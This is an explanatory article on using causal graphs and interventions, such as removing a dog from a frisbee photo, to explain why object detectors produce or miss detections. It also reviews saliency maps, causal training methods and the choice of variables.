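# Causal graphical models for explaining the outputs of object detectors

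## Object detectors, causal graphs and why the two are combined

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds objects in an image. For each object, it returns a detection, which consists of a rectangular box, a class label such as "dog" or "frisbee", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras run detectors, and the people responsible for them often want to know why a box appeared, or why one that should have appeared did not.

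A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a cycle. Its variables can include a detector's output and properties of the scene, such as whether a dog is present or how far away the camera was. An arrow from a property to the output means that changing the property would change the output. Researchers combine causal graphs with detectors to distinguish such properties from others that merely tend to appear in the same pictures.

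### From pixels to detections

The steps are easiest to see in the older two-stage design. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first passes the image through a stack of filters that turns the pixels into a coarse grid of numerical features. At each point of the grid, a small network gives nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to hold an object of any class) and a correction to their edges. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels yields roughly 20,000 of these candidate boxes.

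Many candidate boxes overlap. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats these steps on the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 boxes. A second network then gives class scores to up to 300 of these and adjusts their edges again.

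One-stage detectors, such as the well-known YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and class scores over the whole grid in a single pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives NMS as the last step of both designs, but this is no longer quite true of the newest models. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), written by the detector's developers, describes a default mode that returns at most 300 detections without NMS. An optional mode produces 8,400 candidates, uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. Transformer-based detectors, a line that began with DETR, also work without NMS.

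Whatever the detector's design, the user sets a confidence threshold and discards detections below it. Evaluators then compare the remaining detections with boxes drawn by human annotators. A detection counts as correct if its label matches the annotation and its IoU with the annotated box reaches a set level, often 0.5. Evaluators count unmatched annotated boxes as misses and unmatched detections as false positives.

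A change in the scene can cause a miss in several ways. It can lower the score below the threshold, for example from 0.52 to 0.48 when the threshold is 0.5. It can leave the score alone and shift the box until it no longer matches the object. Where NMS is in use, it can also raise the score of a neighbouring box, which then suppresses the correct one. An explanation therefore has to specify in advance which of these outputs it explains.

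Context, meaning everything in the image outside the object, can influence detection from the start. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried, the features at each grid point depend on a patch of 228 × 228 pixels, while the smallest reference boxes cover 128 × 128. About two thirds of the patch therefore lies outside such a box.

### A causal graph for a frisbee detector

In a simplified example, a detector looks for frisbees in photographs from a park, and the outcome is the score it gives the frisbee before the threshold is applied. The only other variables are the camera's distance, whether a dog is in the frame, and how large the frisbee appears. When the photographer steps back, the frame takes in more of the park, including the dog, and the frisbee looks smaller. Arrows therefore run from distance to dog and from distance to size. The dog and the size may each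 affect the score, so an arrow also runs from each of them to the score. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) report a real case like this in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, where one detector missed a frisbee after they painted the dog out of the picture.

"Direct" is a relative word here. An arrow marks a direct cause relative to the variables on the graph, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out; a finer graph might put further steps between the dog and the score. A structural causal model adds an equation and a noise term U for each variable:

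```
distance = U1
dog      = f(distance, U2)
size     = g(distance, U3)
score    = h(dog, size, U4)
```

U4 stands for whatever else varies from picture to picture, such as motion blur or evening light. It is not randomness inside the detector, because a trained detector normally gives the same score each time it runs on the same image.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The expression do(dog = 1) replaces the second equation with the constant 1, which cuts the arrow from distance to dog and leaves every other equation as it was. The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference in the mean outcome between two interventions on the same variable:

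ACE = E[score | do(dog = 1)] − E[score | do(dog = 0)]

If the mean score were 0.70 with a dog put into every photograph and 0.62 with every dog taken out, the ACE would be 0.08. (The numbers are invented.)

The frisbee graph contains the three patterns from which all larger causal graphs are built, and each affects the data in its own way. The path from distance through size to score is a chain. It creates an association between distance and score, but not among photographs in which the frisbee has the same size. A parallel chain runs through the dog, so distance and score are independent only when both the size and the value of the dog variable are fixed.

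Distance is also a common cause, or confounder, of dog and size. Photographs with dogs tend to have small frisbees, even though the dog's presence and the frisbee's size don't affect each other. This association disappears among photographs taken from the same distance.

A common effect, or collider, behaves the opposite way. Dog and size both have arrows into the score. Among photographs taken from one distance, the two are unrelated, but they become associated if someone keeps only the photographs in which the score cleared the threshold. If a dog raises the score, a small frisbee that cleared the threshold is more likely than a large one to have had a dog beside it. Anyone who studies only the detections that a detector returned has made this selection, probably without meaning to.

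The graph helps to separate three kinds of question about the detector. A question of association concerns photographs as they come, such as whether frisbees score higher in pictures with dogs. Differences in distance can hide the dog's effect in this comparison. Dogs could raise the score of every frisbee while pictures with dogs still had lower scores on average, because the frisbees in those pictures are farther away and look smaller. The standard correction is to compare pictures taken at similar distances. A question of intervention asks what would happen to the mean score if someone put a dog into every picture or removed it from every one. A counterfactual question concerns a single existing photograph. If a frisbee scored 0.64 with a dog beside it, what would it have scored without the dog? Answering this requires keeping the picture's blur, light and distance unchanged, which in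 the model means keeping its noise terms.

Recent evidence on context shows why it matters whether a question is about association or cause. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often than chance two classes share an image in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They then compared detectors' results on objects in typical pairings, such as a dog with a frisbee, and atypical ones, such as a dog with a spoon. They used average precision (AP), a score up to 100 that falls with misses and false positives. AP was lower in atypical pairings by 9.5 points for the smaller of two versions of the detector Co-DINO, 5.4 points for the larger, and 6.3 points for Grounding DINO, which accepts class names as free text. These differences are associations, and other features of the scene could contribute to them. A dog photographed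 near a spoon is probably indoors and may be half under a table, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those conditions from the effect of the spoon.

Gairola and colleagues also generated synthetic scenes in which they chose the companion objects. In these scenes, the smaller Co-DINO, after standard training on COCO, reached 85.5 AP with four typical companions and 77.3 AP with four atypical ones. This is closer to an intervention because photographers' habits no longer determine which objects appear together. However, each scene is still rendered separately, rather than being the same scene with one object replaced.

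### What a heat map can settle

The more familiar way to explain a detection is a heat map laid over the image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which makes such a map without access to the detector's internals.

1. Choose the target: a box and a label to explain. The detector need not have produced it, so the target can be an object that it missed.
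2. Make random masks, 5,000 in most of the published examples. Each starts as a 16 × 16 grid whose cells are kept or blacked out with equal probability, and is then enlarged, smoothed and shifted at random to cover the image.
3. Run the detector on the image under each mask and collect all its candidate boxes.
4. Compare each candidate with the target. The similarity is the product of their IoU, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector gives one, the candidate's objectness score. Because these multiply, a low value on any of them makes the whole low. The best candidate's similarity becomes the weight of that mask.
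5. Add up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight. Pixels that were visible when the target survived end up with high totals.

On a graphics processor of the time this took about 70 seconds per image for the one-stage YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran it on versions of those two detectors trained on COCO, and the maps often extended beyond the bounding box. The map for a detection of skis highlighted the ski poles. The average map for detected sinks was bright above the sink, where the tap is, although COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. In another image, the area around a television accounted for the label "microwave". The map for a backpack that the detector had missed was still bright on the straps.

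In the most convincing test of D-RISE, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They trained YOLOv3 on an altered copy of COCO in which a blue dot marked the top-left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in bare background, and the D-RISE map for that false positive highlighted the dot. D-RISE also scored 97% in the "pointing game", which measures how often a map's brightest pixel falls inside the true box, but this score gives little information about context because a map does well on this test by staying on the object.

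Sani and colleagues object that feature-importance measures are associational. This objection does not really apply to D-RISE, because its masks are random and so nothing in the scene can confound them. If each pixel is treated as either visible or hidden, dividing its total similarity score by the number of masks that left it visible estimates the mean similarity when it is visible. If pixels are visible half the time, this mean exceeds the overall mean by half the average causal effect (ACE) of showing the pixel rather than hiding it. A D-RISE map is therefore a map of ACEs, up to scale and a constant.

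But these are the effects of blacking out patches in an image that is already about half black. Suppose the map for a frisbee is bright over the dog. The mask that hid the dog also hid its outline, the texture of its fur, the contrast of brown against green grass and perhaps a shadow. The score might depend on any of these and the map would look the same, so the map shows where the score is sensitive but not which property it is sensitive to. Some properties have no location for the map to highlight. Covering half the frisbee reduces its visible area but also hides the rim and the printing, and no arrangement of black patches can reduce the camera's distance from the scene.

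A bright patch also doesn't show whether using that region helps or hurts the detector. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) reports that when Faster R-CNN saw only the contents of the true box, its result fell by 61% for bottles but improved by 2% for sinks. The sink result seems inconsistent with the bright taps. One possible explanation is that the average map covers only sinks the detector found, where the tap helped, while for other sinks the rest of the kitchen hurt detection as much as the tap helped it.

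Dreyer and colleagues raise a related complaint, that heat maps for detectors tend to resemble the predicted box and so add little to it. They trace the score back through individual channels of the network and collect sample image patches for each channel, which gives some idea of both what the detector picks up and where. A causal graph is also meant to show what the detector picks up, but it starts from properties that people can name and represents which of them affect the score.

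### Explanation as a question about manipulation

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation answers a question about what would have been different. In the version that Sani and colleagues adopt, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. This definition handles cases that were problems for older theories, which defined explanation in terms of logical derivation or probability. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although either can be calculated from the other. Similarly, a lack of water doesn't explain why a rock is not alive, because watering the rock would have changed nothing.

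Detectors suit this account unusually well because an engineer can edit a picture, run the same network again and compare the scores thousands of times, which no doctor can do with a patient. The direction of some of the arrows is also settled, since Sani and colleagues assume that the content of an image can affect the prediction and never the reverse. The answers also help the engineer decide which training pictures to add. If the score depends on whether a dog is present, the engineer should add pictures of frisbees without dogs. If it depends only on the frisbee's size, those pictures would not help, and the engineer should collect pictures of distant frisbees instead.

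Under this definition, the dog counts as a cause if even one intervention on it shifts the frisbee score under one set of conditions, however rare, so an arrow needs an effect size next to it. The definition also concerns kinds of event, such as dogs and frisbee scores in general, whereas someone asking why the detector missed a frisbee wants an explanation of that particular case.

Sani and colleagues acknowledge that a network computes its output from pixels and contains no variable named "dog", so a graph over dogs and distances is a deliberately coarse approximation of that computation. They consider it useful as long as the network's internal features roughly correspond to the named properties. They tested their method on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, using bird images and chest X-rays. A detector also predicts boxes and applies thresholds and sometimes non-maximum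 suppression (NMS), so the approximation has to hold through those steps as well.

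## Which causal relations the graph describes

The frisbee graph above ends in a score, so it describes a trained detector. Researchers draw similar graphs for two other purposes, and an arrow between a dog and a frisbee means something different in each.

In a world graph, an arrow from dog to frisbee means that the frisbee is in the scene because of the dog, as when an owner brings a frisbee to the park for the dog. In a training graph, the arrow means that the detector learned to use the look of a dog as evidence for a frisbee because many training photographs showed dogs beside frisbees. In an output graph, it means that adding a dog to the picture changes the finished detector's frisbee score.

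An arrow can appear in one of these graphs but not in another. If an engineer trained a detector only on frisbees pasted onto random backgrounds, its frisbee score would probably not depend on dogs, even though people would still bring frisbees to the park for their dogs. Conversely, the blue dots that Petsiuk and colleagues added to training pictures of fire hydrants affected what the detector learned and then its output, but they have no effect on where hydrants stand.

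Mixing up the graphs can even produce a cycle. Dreyer and colleagues altered a network's internal features for people and measured the effect on surfboard detections, then did the reverse. Altering the person features had a larger effect on surfboard detections than altering the surfboard features had on person detections. They expected this because 97% of surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, while only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. A graph with one node for "person" and one for "surfboard" would need arrows in both directions. An output graph avoids this because it has separate variables for a person in the image and the detector's score for "person".

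### Causes in the world

Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, asked whether ordinary photographs contain evidence about the world graph. Their example is a car on a bridge. Removing the car would leave the bridge in place, but without the bridge the car could not stay where it is. They count bridges as a cause of cars if removing the bridges would make cars disappear in more images than removing the cars would make bridges disappear.

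Since nobody can remove the bridges, they looked for the direction of causation in the statistics. Suppose y = x + e, where x and the noise e are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of x, y can fall anywhere in a range of width 1. In the other direction, the uncertainty varies: if y is 1, x could be anything from 0 to 1, but if y is 0.1, x must lie between 0 and 0.1. A model of the form "cause plus independent noise" therefore fits only from x to y. (The asymmetry disappears in some special cases, such as when x and e both follow a bell curve.)

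Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise patterns of this kind in artificial scatterplots whose causal direction they knew. On a standard set of 100 real pairs of variables, it gave the right direction for 79%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

They then applied it to photographs from COCO. An image classifier gave each photograph 512 feature scores, and a second network used those features to score it for 20 object categories. For each category, the direction network selected the 1% of features (about five) that looked most like causes of the object and the 1% that looked most like its effects. The researchers expected the effects to lie mainly inside the object's box, because many of an object's effects are its own parts, such as a car's wheels. Context could be a cause, as when asphalt helps to explain why a car is there, or an effect, as when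 the car casts a shadow.

To check this, the researchers measured how much each feature changed when they blacked out the objects in every photograph, and again when they blacked out everything else. In all 20 categories, features classed as effects depended more on the object's pixels than features classed as causes. They calculated the probability of this happening by chance as 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The pattern held in 16 categories when they used the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%. They found no consistent link between context and causes. Ranking features by correlation alone did not produce the pattern.

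The one-in-a-million figure is correct only if the 20 categories behave like independent coin tosses. They shared 512 features and many photographs, so the true probability is probably higher. The direction network also could not output "common cause" for a pair of variables, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control confounding or selection in the photographs. Some of the strongest links they found between whole objects seem to come from confounding. "Dining table causes bottle" is plausible, since the bottle needs something to stand on. But "bus causes car" is harder to believe, because removing a bus from a street leaves the cars there, and a busy road would explain both.

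The experiment also shows how much a world graph can differ from the computation used to find it. In the software, feature scores affect category scores, but not the reverse. The direction network could still classify wheels as an effect of cars, because the scores were only proxies for real wheels and cars.

A more recent approach has a model draw the world graph for a single picture. For *CauSight*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) employed 50 annotators to label 32,256 images with 185,321 causal arrows. An annotator drew an arrow from one object to another only if the two touched, the first kept the second in its current state, and removing the first would end that state. If a laptop supports some books and a glass stands on the books, the arrows run from laptop to books and from books to glass. Under these rules, an arrow runs from a dog to a frisbee in its mouth but not to a frisbee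 it is chasing, although a detector's frisbee score could depend on the dog in both pictures.

CauSight is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and replies in text. Zhang and colleagues started with a general model with 7 billion parameters, trained it on worked examples of reasoning from a larger model, then rewarded it for arrows that matched the annotators'. Averaged over two test sets of 350 images, CauSight found 31.2% of the annotated arrows, and 45.5% of the arrows it drew were correct. GPT-4.1, a general model from the same year, found 10.2% of the annotated arrows, and 9.6% of the arrows it drew were correct.

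An arrow counted only if the model also placed boxes accurately around both objects, and this explains most of what CauSight missed. On the COCO images, it located both objects for 37.2% of the arrows and drew 34.2% of all arrows correctly, so it usually judged the causal relation correctly once it had found the objects. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.0% and 16.5%. All of these figures measure agreement with people who judged from a picture what would fall over, and nobody checked those judgements by moving the objects.

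### Causes of what a detector learns

Training graphs include the training data, the features a network learns from them and the labels. Papers mostly use these graphs to argue for a training method, drawing context as a confounder and then changing the training to block its influence.

Shao, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention*, did this for networks that learn to locate an object without ever seeing a box. Such a network is really an image classifier. It learns from labels for whole images, and a box comes from the region that contributed most to the winning class. If nearly every duck in the training images is on water, the region spreads onto the water and the box is too large. In their graph, context affects both the image features and the label, so they apply back-door adjustment, which averages over the contexts c:

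P(label | do(features)) = Σ P(label | features, c) · P(c)

With n classes, each class's typical context gets a weight of 1/n, so the network's prediction for the duck should be averaged over the usual surroundings of every class, not only water. Running the network once per context would be slow, so Shao and colleagues approximate the sum by combining the contexts inside the network. But the design they built stores one map per class and uses only the map of the highest-scoring class, so it doesn't average over the classes at all.

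*Random Boxes Are Open-world Object Detectors* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that learn some classes from labelled boxes and should report any other object as "unknown". The part of the detector that proposes boxes normally learns only from the known classes, so it tends to miss other objects. In the paper's graph, the training data are a common cause of the proposed boxes and the predicted labels. Wang and colleagues remove the arrow from the training data to the boxes by drawing 500 random boxes per image at every training step. They call the boxes an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects a cause of interest and has no other connection to the outcome. The reasoning is also that of a randomised trial, since only chance decides which boxes the detector learns from.

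In *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a detector on driving images from clear days and test it on images of night, rain and fog. In their graph, the scene and object properties such as colour and viewing angle are confounders, and only distinctive properties such as shape determine the label. During training, they alter the objects and the background separately, for example by blurring them or changing their colours, and penalise the network if its attention or class predictions differ between the original and altered images.

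All three methods improved on their baselines, but in each case other changes produced more than half of the gain:

| Method | Measure | Baseline | With other changes | With the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Birds correctly named and located (%) | 52.5 | 57.2 (second classifier) | 58.4 (stored context maps) |
| Wang and colleagues | AP on known classes | 51.8 | 59.7 (new matching rule) | 61.8 (random boxes) |
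| Liu and colleagues | AP on clear nights | 35.8 | 38.6 (altered images) | 40.8 (penalties) |

The altered images also follow from Liu and colleagues' graph, but engineers routinely alter training images without drawing one. Shao and colleagues' full method gained only 0.16 percentage points on ImageNet, where backgrounds are more varied.

Even the gain from the final step does not show that the graph is true, because something else about that step could have produced it. For example, random boxes are also more varied than learned ones. Wang and colleagues also tried selective search, an older algorithm that proposes boxes by grouping similar pixels. It does not learn from labels, so it should remove most of the same bias. But its AP on known classes was 57.3, lower than the 59.0 of a learned proposal network. Its recall of unknown objects was 9.1%, only slightly above the learned network's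 8.6% and below the 10.6% of random boxes. Cutting the arrow therefore cannot be the only reason random boxes did better.

Liu and colleagues' penalties raised the night score but lowered the score on clear days from 60.4 to 58.6. They conclude that the network lost information that was useful only on clear days. This explanation fits their graph, but any penalty that made the network fit its training images less closely might have had the same effect.

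The graphs also conflict. Shao and colleagues keep a path from context to label and argue that localisation would be impossible without it, whereas Liu and colleagues make the label depend only on features of the object. Both graphs could be right because the tasks differ, but better scores on each task don't establish whether they are.

An engineer could test the training graph directly by intervening on the training data, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with the blue dots. The engineer would train one detector on frisbee photographs with dogs and another on the same photographs with the dogs edited out. If the graph is right, adding a dog to a new picture should raise the first detector's frisbee score more than the second's.

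### Causes of a trained detector's output

Once training ends, the detector is a fixed function. Sani and colleagues write its prediction as Ŷ = f(X), where X is all the pixels. The dog, the camera's distance and the time of day can affect the score only by changing the pixels, and two identical images get identical scores even if they show different scenes. The arrow from dog to score in the frisbee graph therefore stands for a path from the dog through the pixels to the score.

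An object's true class affects the detector's score only through the pixels. If a paper plate in flight produced exactly the same pixels as a frisbee, it would get the same frisbee score. Changing the annotator's label for a test image from "frisbee" to "plate" could turn a correct detection into a false positive in the evaluation, but it would not change the detector's output. In a graph of the training process, however, the label is a cause, since relabelling the training images and training again would produce a different detector.

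For any good detector, the true label and the score are strongly correlated, and an arrow between them may remain in the learned graph after the analyst has accounted for size, colour and every other listed property. That arrow must represent some visible property missing from the list, perhaps the curve of the rim.

Two outputs of the detector can likewise be correlated without one causing the other. If frisbee scores are higher in pictures where the detector also reports a dog, the dog's detection did not necessarily raise them, because both outputs come from the same pixels. A dog in the picture could also affect the frisbee's score even if the detector fails to report the dog.

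An output graph usually contains part of the world graph, because Sani and colleagues allow the scene properties to affect one another or share causes. In the frisbee example, the arrows from distance to dog and from distance to size describe how people take photographs in the park, and only the arrows into the score describe the detector. Installing a new detector would replace the equation for the score and leave the others unchanged. Using the old detector at a beach would keep the score's equation and replace the others, but the dog's average effect on the score could still change, for instance if dogs matter most when the frisbee looks small and people at the beach stand farther away.

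A result about a type of output across many images may reveal little about one particular detection. When Dreyer and colleagues altered a network's internal features for dogs, the raw frisbee score fell by about 6% on average across images with a dog and did not change significantly in images without one. This average does not show which frisbees the detector would miss without the dog. The detector did miss one frisbee after they painted the dog out, but a single case does not show how often this happens. An ACE of 0.08 could mean that a dog adds 0.08 to every frisbee's score, or that it adds 0.40 in a fifth of the pictures and nothing in the rest. Finding out how much the dog adds to a particular frisbee's score requires asking a counterfactual question about that picture.

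## Choosing the scene, context and object variables

### The outcome

The frisbee graph ends in a score, but it could equally end in whether the detector found the frisbee, how many false positives it returned, or how closely its box fitted. These outcomes can disagree about a single photograph. Suppose an analyst edits the dog out of a picture and runs the detector on both versions, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a required IoU of 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

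| Outcome | With the dog | Without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the frisbee's true box | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Frisbee matched | yes | yes |
| False positives | 1 | 0 |
| IoU of the matched box | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The dog raises the score but doesn't affect whether the detector finds the frisbee. It also causes the detector to report its white ear as a second frisbee, with a score of 0.55, and to stretch the real frisbee's box towards the dog's nose. With the same scores but a threshold of 0.6, removing the dog causes a miss, the false positive is absent from both versions, and the last row has no value without the dog because no matched box remains.

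The score at a fixed box is the most sensitive of these outcomes. The analyst records the highest frisbee score, before thresholding and NMS, among all candidates whose IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. This score exists even for most frisbees the detector missed, and it reflects changes too small to affect the final result. But people who use the detector see only the final result, so they may care more about the match.

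Matching requires a rule for choosing between detections of the same object. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a tool for sorting detectors' errors, matches each annotated object to the detection of its class with the highest IoU. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) instead matches detections in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Suppose a detector puts two boxes on one frisbee, one with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6, the other with a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.8. Both rules give one match and one false positive, but the rule in *TIDE* matches the box that scored 0.7, while the other rule matches the box that scored 0.9. Adeniji et al. also kept every detection that scored at least 0.10, so their counts can include false positives that a user with a threshold of 0.5 would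 not see.

The application matters too. Bolya and colleagues point out that the label arguably matters more than the box in tumour detection, because someone can correct the position by hand, while a robot that grips objects needs an accurate box.

Some studies use one outcome for the whole image. Mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over classes, is a poor choice because averaging can hide individual misses. For this reason *LFA* (2026), which predicts detector errors in automated driving, labels an image as an error if the detector misses even one annotated object. But this outcome depends heavily on the number of objects. If a detector misses each object with probability 0.1, independently of the others, it makes an error in 10% of images with one object and 65% of images with ten.

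### Where a miss begins

A miss can begin at several points inside a detector. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced the misses of two detectors on COCO, requiring an IoU of 0.5 and a class score of 0.3 to count an object as detected. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, missed 32.7%.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN (% of misses) | RetinaNet (% of misses) |
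|---|---|---|
| No candidate box in the right place | 20.0 | 5.9 |
| Adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Well-placed boxes scored as background | 58.2 | 77.9 |
| Well-placed box scored as another class | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| A worse box suppressed the correct one | 7.1 | 6.6 |

RetinaNet scores every reference box (163,206 in a 640 × 480 pixel image), so it rarely lacks a candidate for an object. Faster R-CNN passes only about 1,000 proposals to its second stage, so it can lose an object before that stage gives the object any class score.

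Miller and colleagues found that when a detector returned a box that overlapped the object poorly, in most cases it had also produced a well-placed box but given it too low a score. Poor overlap can therefore result from the scoring rather than from the part of the detector that adjusts boxes, so box overlap as an outcome variable partly measures the scores.

More recently, *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) analysed 15,215 misses by a drone detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. In 67.6% of the misses, a well-placed box scored below the threshold. Poor overlap accounted for 21.7% and NMS for 8.7%. In the remaining 302 misses (2.0%), no candidate overlapped the drone, and in all of them the camera had recorded no activity inside the drone's true box. In a sample of 302 detected drones, the lowest count of active pixels was 14 and the median was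 232.

Low scores and missing candidates can have different causes, so an analyst may want a separate node for whether a candidate exists. Without that node, the fixed-box score has no natural value for images with no candidate, and leaving those images out would remove the detector's worst failures from the analysis.

### Macro-variables and visual causes

The nodes that feed into the outcome are usually macro-variables. Formally, a macro-variable is a function h that gives every possible image X a value Z = h(X), with many images sharing each value. "Dog present" is 1 for every image that shows a dog and 0 for all others. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, stress that the pixels constitute the dog's presence in the image rather than cause it, just as atoms constitute a table, because nobody can change whether the image shows a dog without changing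 its pixels.

"Visual Causal Feature Learning" defines the "visual cause" of a behaviour, which could be a person's response to an image or a neuron's firing. In its example, two hidden coins determine what a black-and-white image contains. If the first lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and the coin also makes the behaviour more likely without acting through the image. If the second lands heads, the image has a horizontal bar, and seeing this bar makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well. But adding a vertical bar to an image does not affect the behaviour, because it does not change how the first coin landed.

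To separate the two bars, Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for changing the pixels to image i while leaving the rest of the world alone. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

where T is the behaviour. The visual cause is the variable that has a different value for each causal class. In the example there are two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Grouping images by how well they predict the behaviour, without manipulation, gives a finer division that also depends on the vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that in almost all cases the causal classes are unions of these predictive classes, so one experiment on each predictive class is enough to find the visual cause.

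Sani and colleagues considered this method for explaining trained networks and found two obstacles. A network's output depends only on the pixels, so the predictive and causal classes are the same. For a detector, each class would contain all the images with a particular score, and the visual cause would be equivalent to the score. The method can also learn to edit an image to move it to another class, but it returns only the edited image, without a label for what changed.

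An analyst who wants an explanation in words therefore has to choose named macro-variables, which capture only part of what determines the score. These variables can be confounded with one another, as dog and size are in the frisbee graph, even though nothing confounds the pixels and the score.

Named macro-variables also need their own definition of an intervention, since several of them can involve the same pixels, as an image's average brightness and the shapes in it do, for example. Chalupka and colleagues define do(C = c′) as a change to an image that gives C the value c′ while every other macro-variable keeps its value, though they accept that this is sometimes impossible. An analyst can use this definition to test a proposed node by checking whether they can describe the picture that should result from setting it.

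### Setting each candidate cause

Imaging conditions pass this test if they are defined narrowly enough. An analyst can set brightness by multiplying every pixel value by 0.5, and blur by applying a filter of known width. "Night" is less clear because it brings headlights, sensor noise and fewer people as well as darkness. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) includes nodes for illumination and occlusion in a model of a driving system's misses, and reports that "day" has varied effects on detection. That may be because daylight includes both low sun and overcast skies.

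Scene type is even vaguer, because changing a park to a beach replaces the ground, the light and many of the objects, so the analyst has to specify which of these should stay the same. One solution is to define the variable as the surface behind the frisbee, with values such as grass, sand and water. This variable is narrower than "scene type", but two people editing the image would make roughly the same change.

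For co-occurring objects, do(dog = 0) is fairly clear except for what should fill the gap. But do(dog = 1) doesn't specify which dog to add, how large it should be, or whether it is leaping at the frisbee or asleep in a corner. If these versions have different effects, the ACE of "dog" is an average over the versions the analyst used, so a report of the effect should describe those versions.

An object's size can mean its real diameter or its apparent size in the image. An analyst can change apparent size by moving the camera, zooming in or pasting a rescaled object. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a tool, Diagnosis, that sorts the objects in each class into five size groups, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%. A "small" bus may therefore cover more pixels than a "large" frisbee, so setting size to "small" means something different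 for each class.

A description of occlusion needs to include both how much of the object is hidden and what hides it. A bush and a second person might each hide half of a pedestrian, but only the person adds another object of the same class. The effect may also depend on whether the head or the legs are hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that, in the driving dataset KITTI, a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average, at 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so the difference is not purely an effect of occlusion. An analysis that used the score of matched detections as the outcome would exclude the missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, who are probably the hardest to detect.

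Pose has a clear meaning when someone can turn the object. Miller and colleagues used a dataset in which a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. The share of Faster R-CNN's misses caused by misclassification was 44 percentage points higher on this dataset than on COCO. They attribute this to viewpoints that were rare in training, although the room and the camera differed too. Setting the pose is harder in an existing photograph, because the photograph doesn't show the object's hidden side.

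Context is the hardest variable to define. Taken literally, do(context = c) means replacing the whole background. But the old background also determined the light on the frisbee, and it may have included a hand that covered part of the rim. If the analyst leaves the frisbee's pixels unchanged, its lighting no longer matches the scene. Adjusting the lighting changes the object as well as its context. A shadow or a reflection could count as part of either the object or the context.

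Coding context as "typical" or "atypical" is also a problem, because typicality is a relation between the object, its surroundings and the photographs used as a reference. A kitchen is a typical background for a cup but an atypical one for a bear, so an analyst could change the context from typical to atypical by replacing the cup with a bear, without touching the background. Typicality is therefore a poor choice of node, though it is useful for summarising results, as in the comparison of typical and atypical pairings by Gairola and colleagues. Interventions are clearer with separate nodes for the surface behind the object, the nearby objects and their positions.

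### Several objects in one image

A causal graph has a fixed list of nodes, but the number of dogs can vary from one park photograph to the next. The simplest solution is to use summary variables, such as the number of dogs or the distance from the frisbee to the nearest one. These lose information, since setting the number of dogs to two doesn't specify where the second dog should go.

*Causal Scene BERT* (2022) keeps the full list of objects. The researchers tested Faster R-CNN on driving scenes and wrote each scene as a sequence of numbers describing the camera and the objects, with more objects giving a longer sequence. To intervene, they had a language model choose a new value for one position in it. The edit is precise, but it concerns one item in one scene, and the researchers still have to group many such edits to reach a general conclusion. (Their "scene graph" records physical relations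 between the items in a scene and is not a causal graph.)

A second problem is that objects in the same image can affect each other's detections. Causal analyses usually assume that units do not affect each other, for instance that treating one patient does not change another's outcome. NMS can break this assumption, because changing one of two nearby frisbees can cause the detector to miss the other. A limit on the number of proposals has a similar effect, because conspicuous objects in a crowded image can push a faint one off the list.

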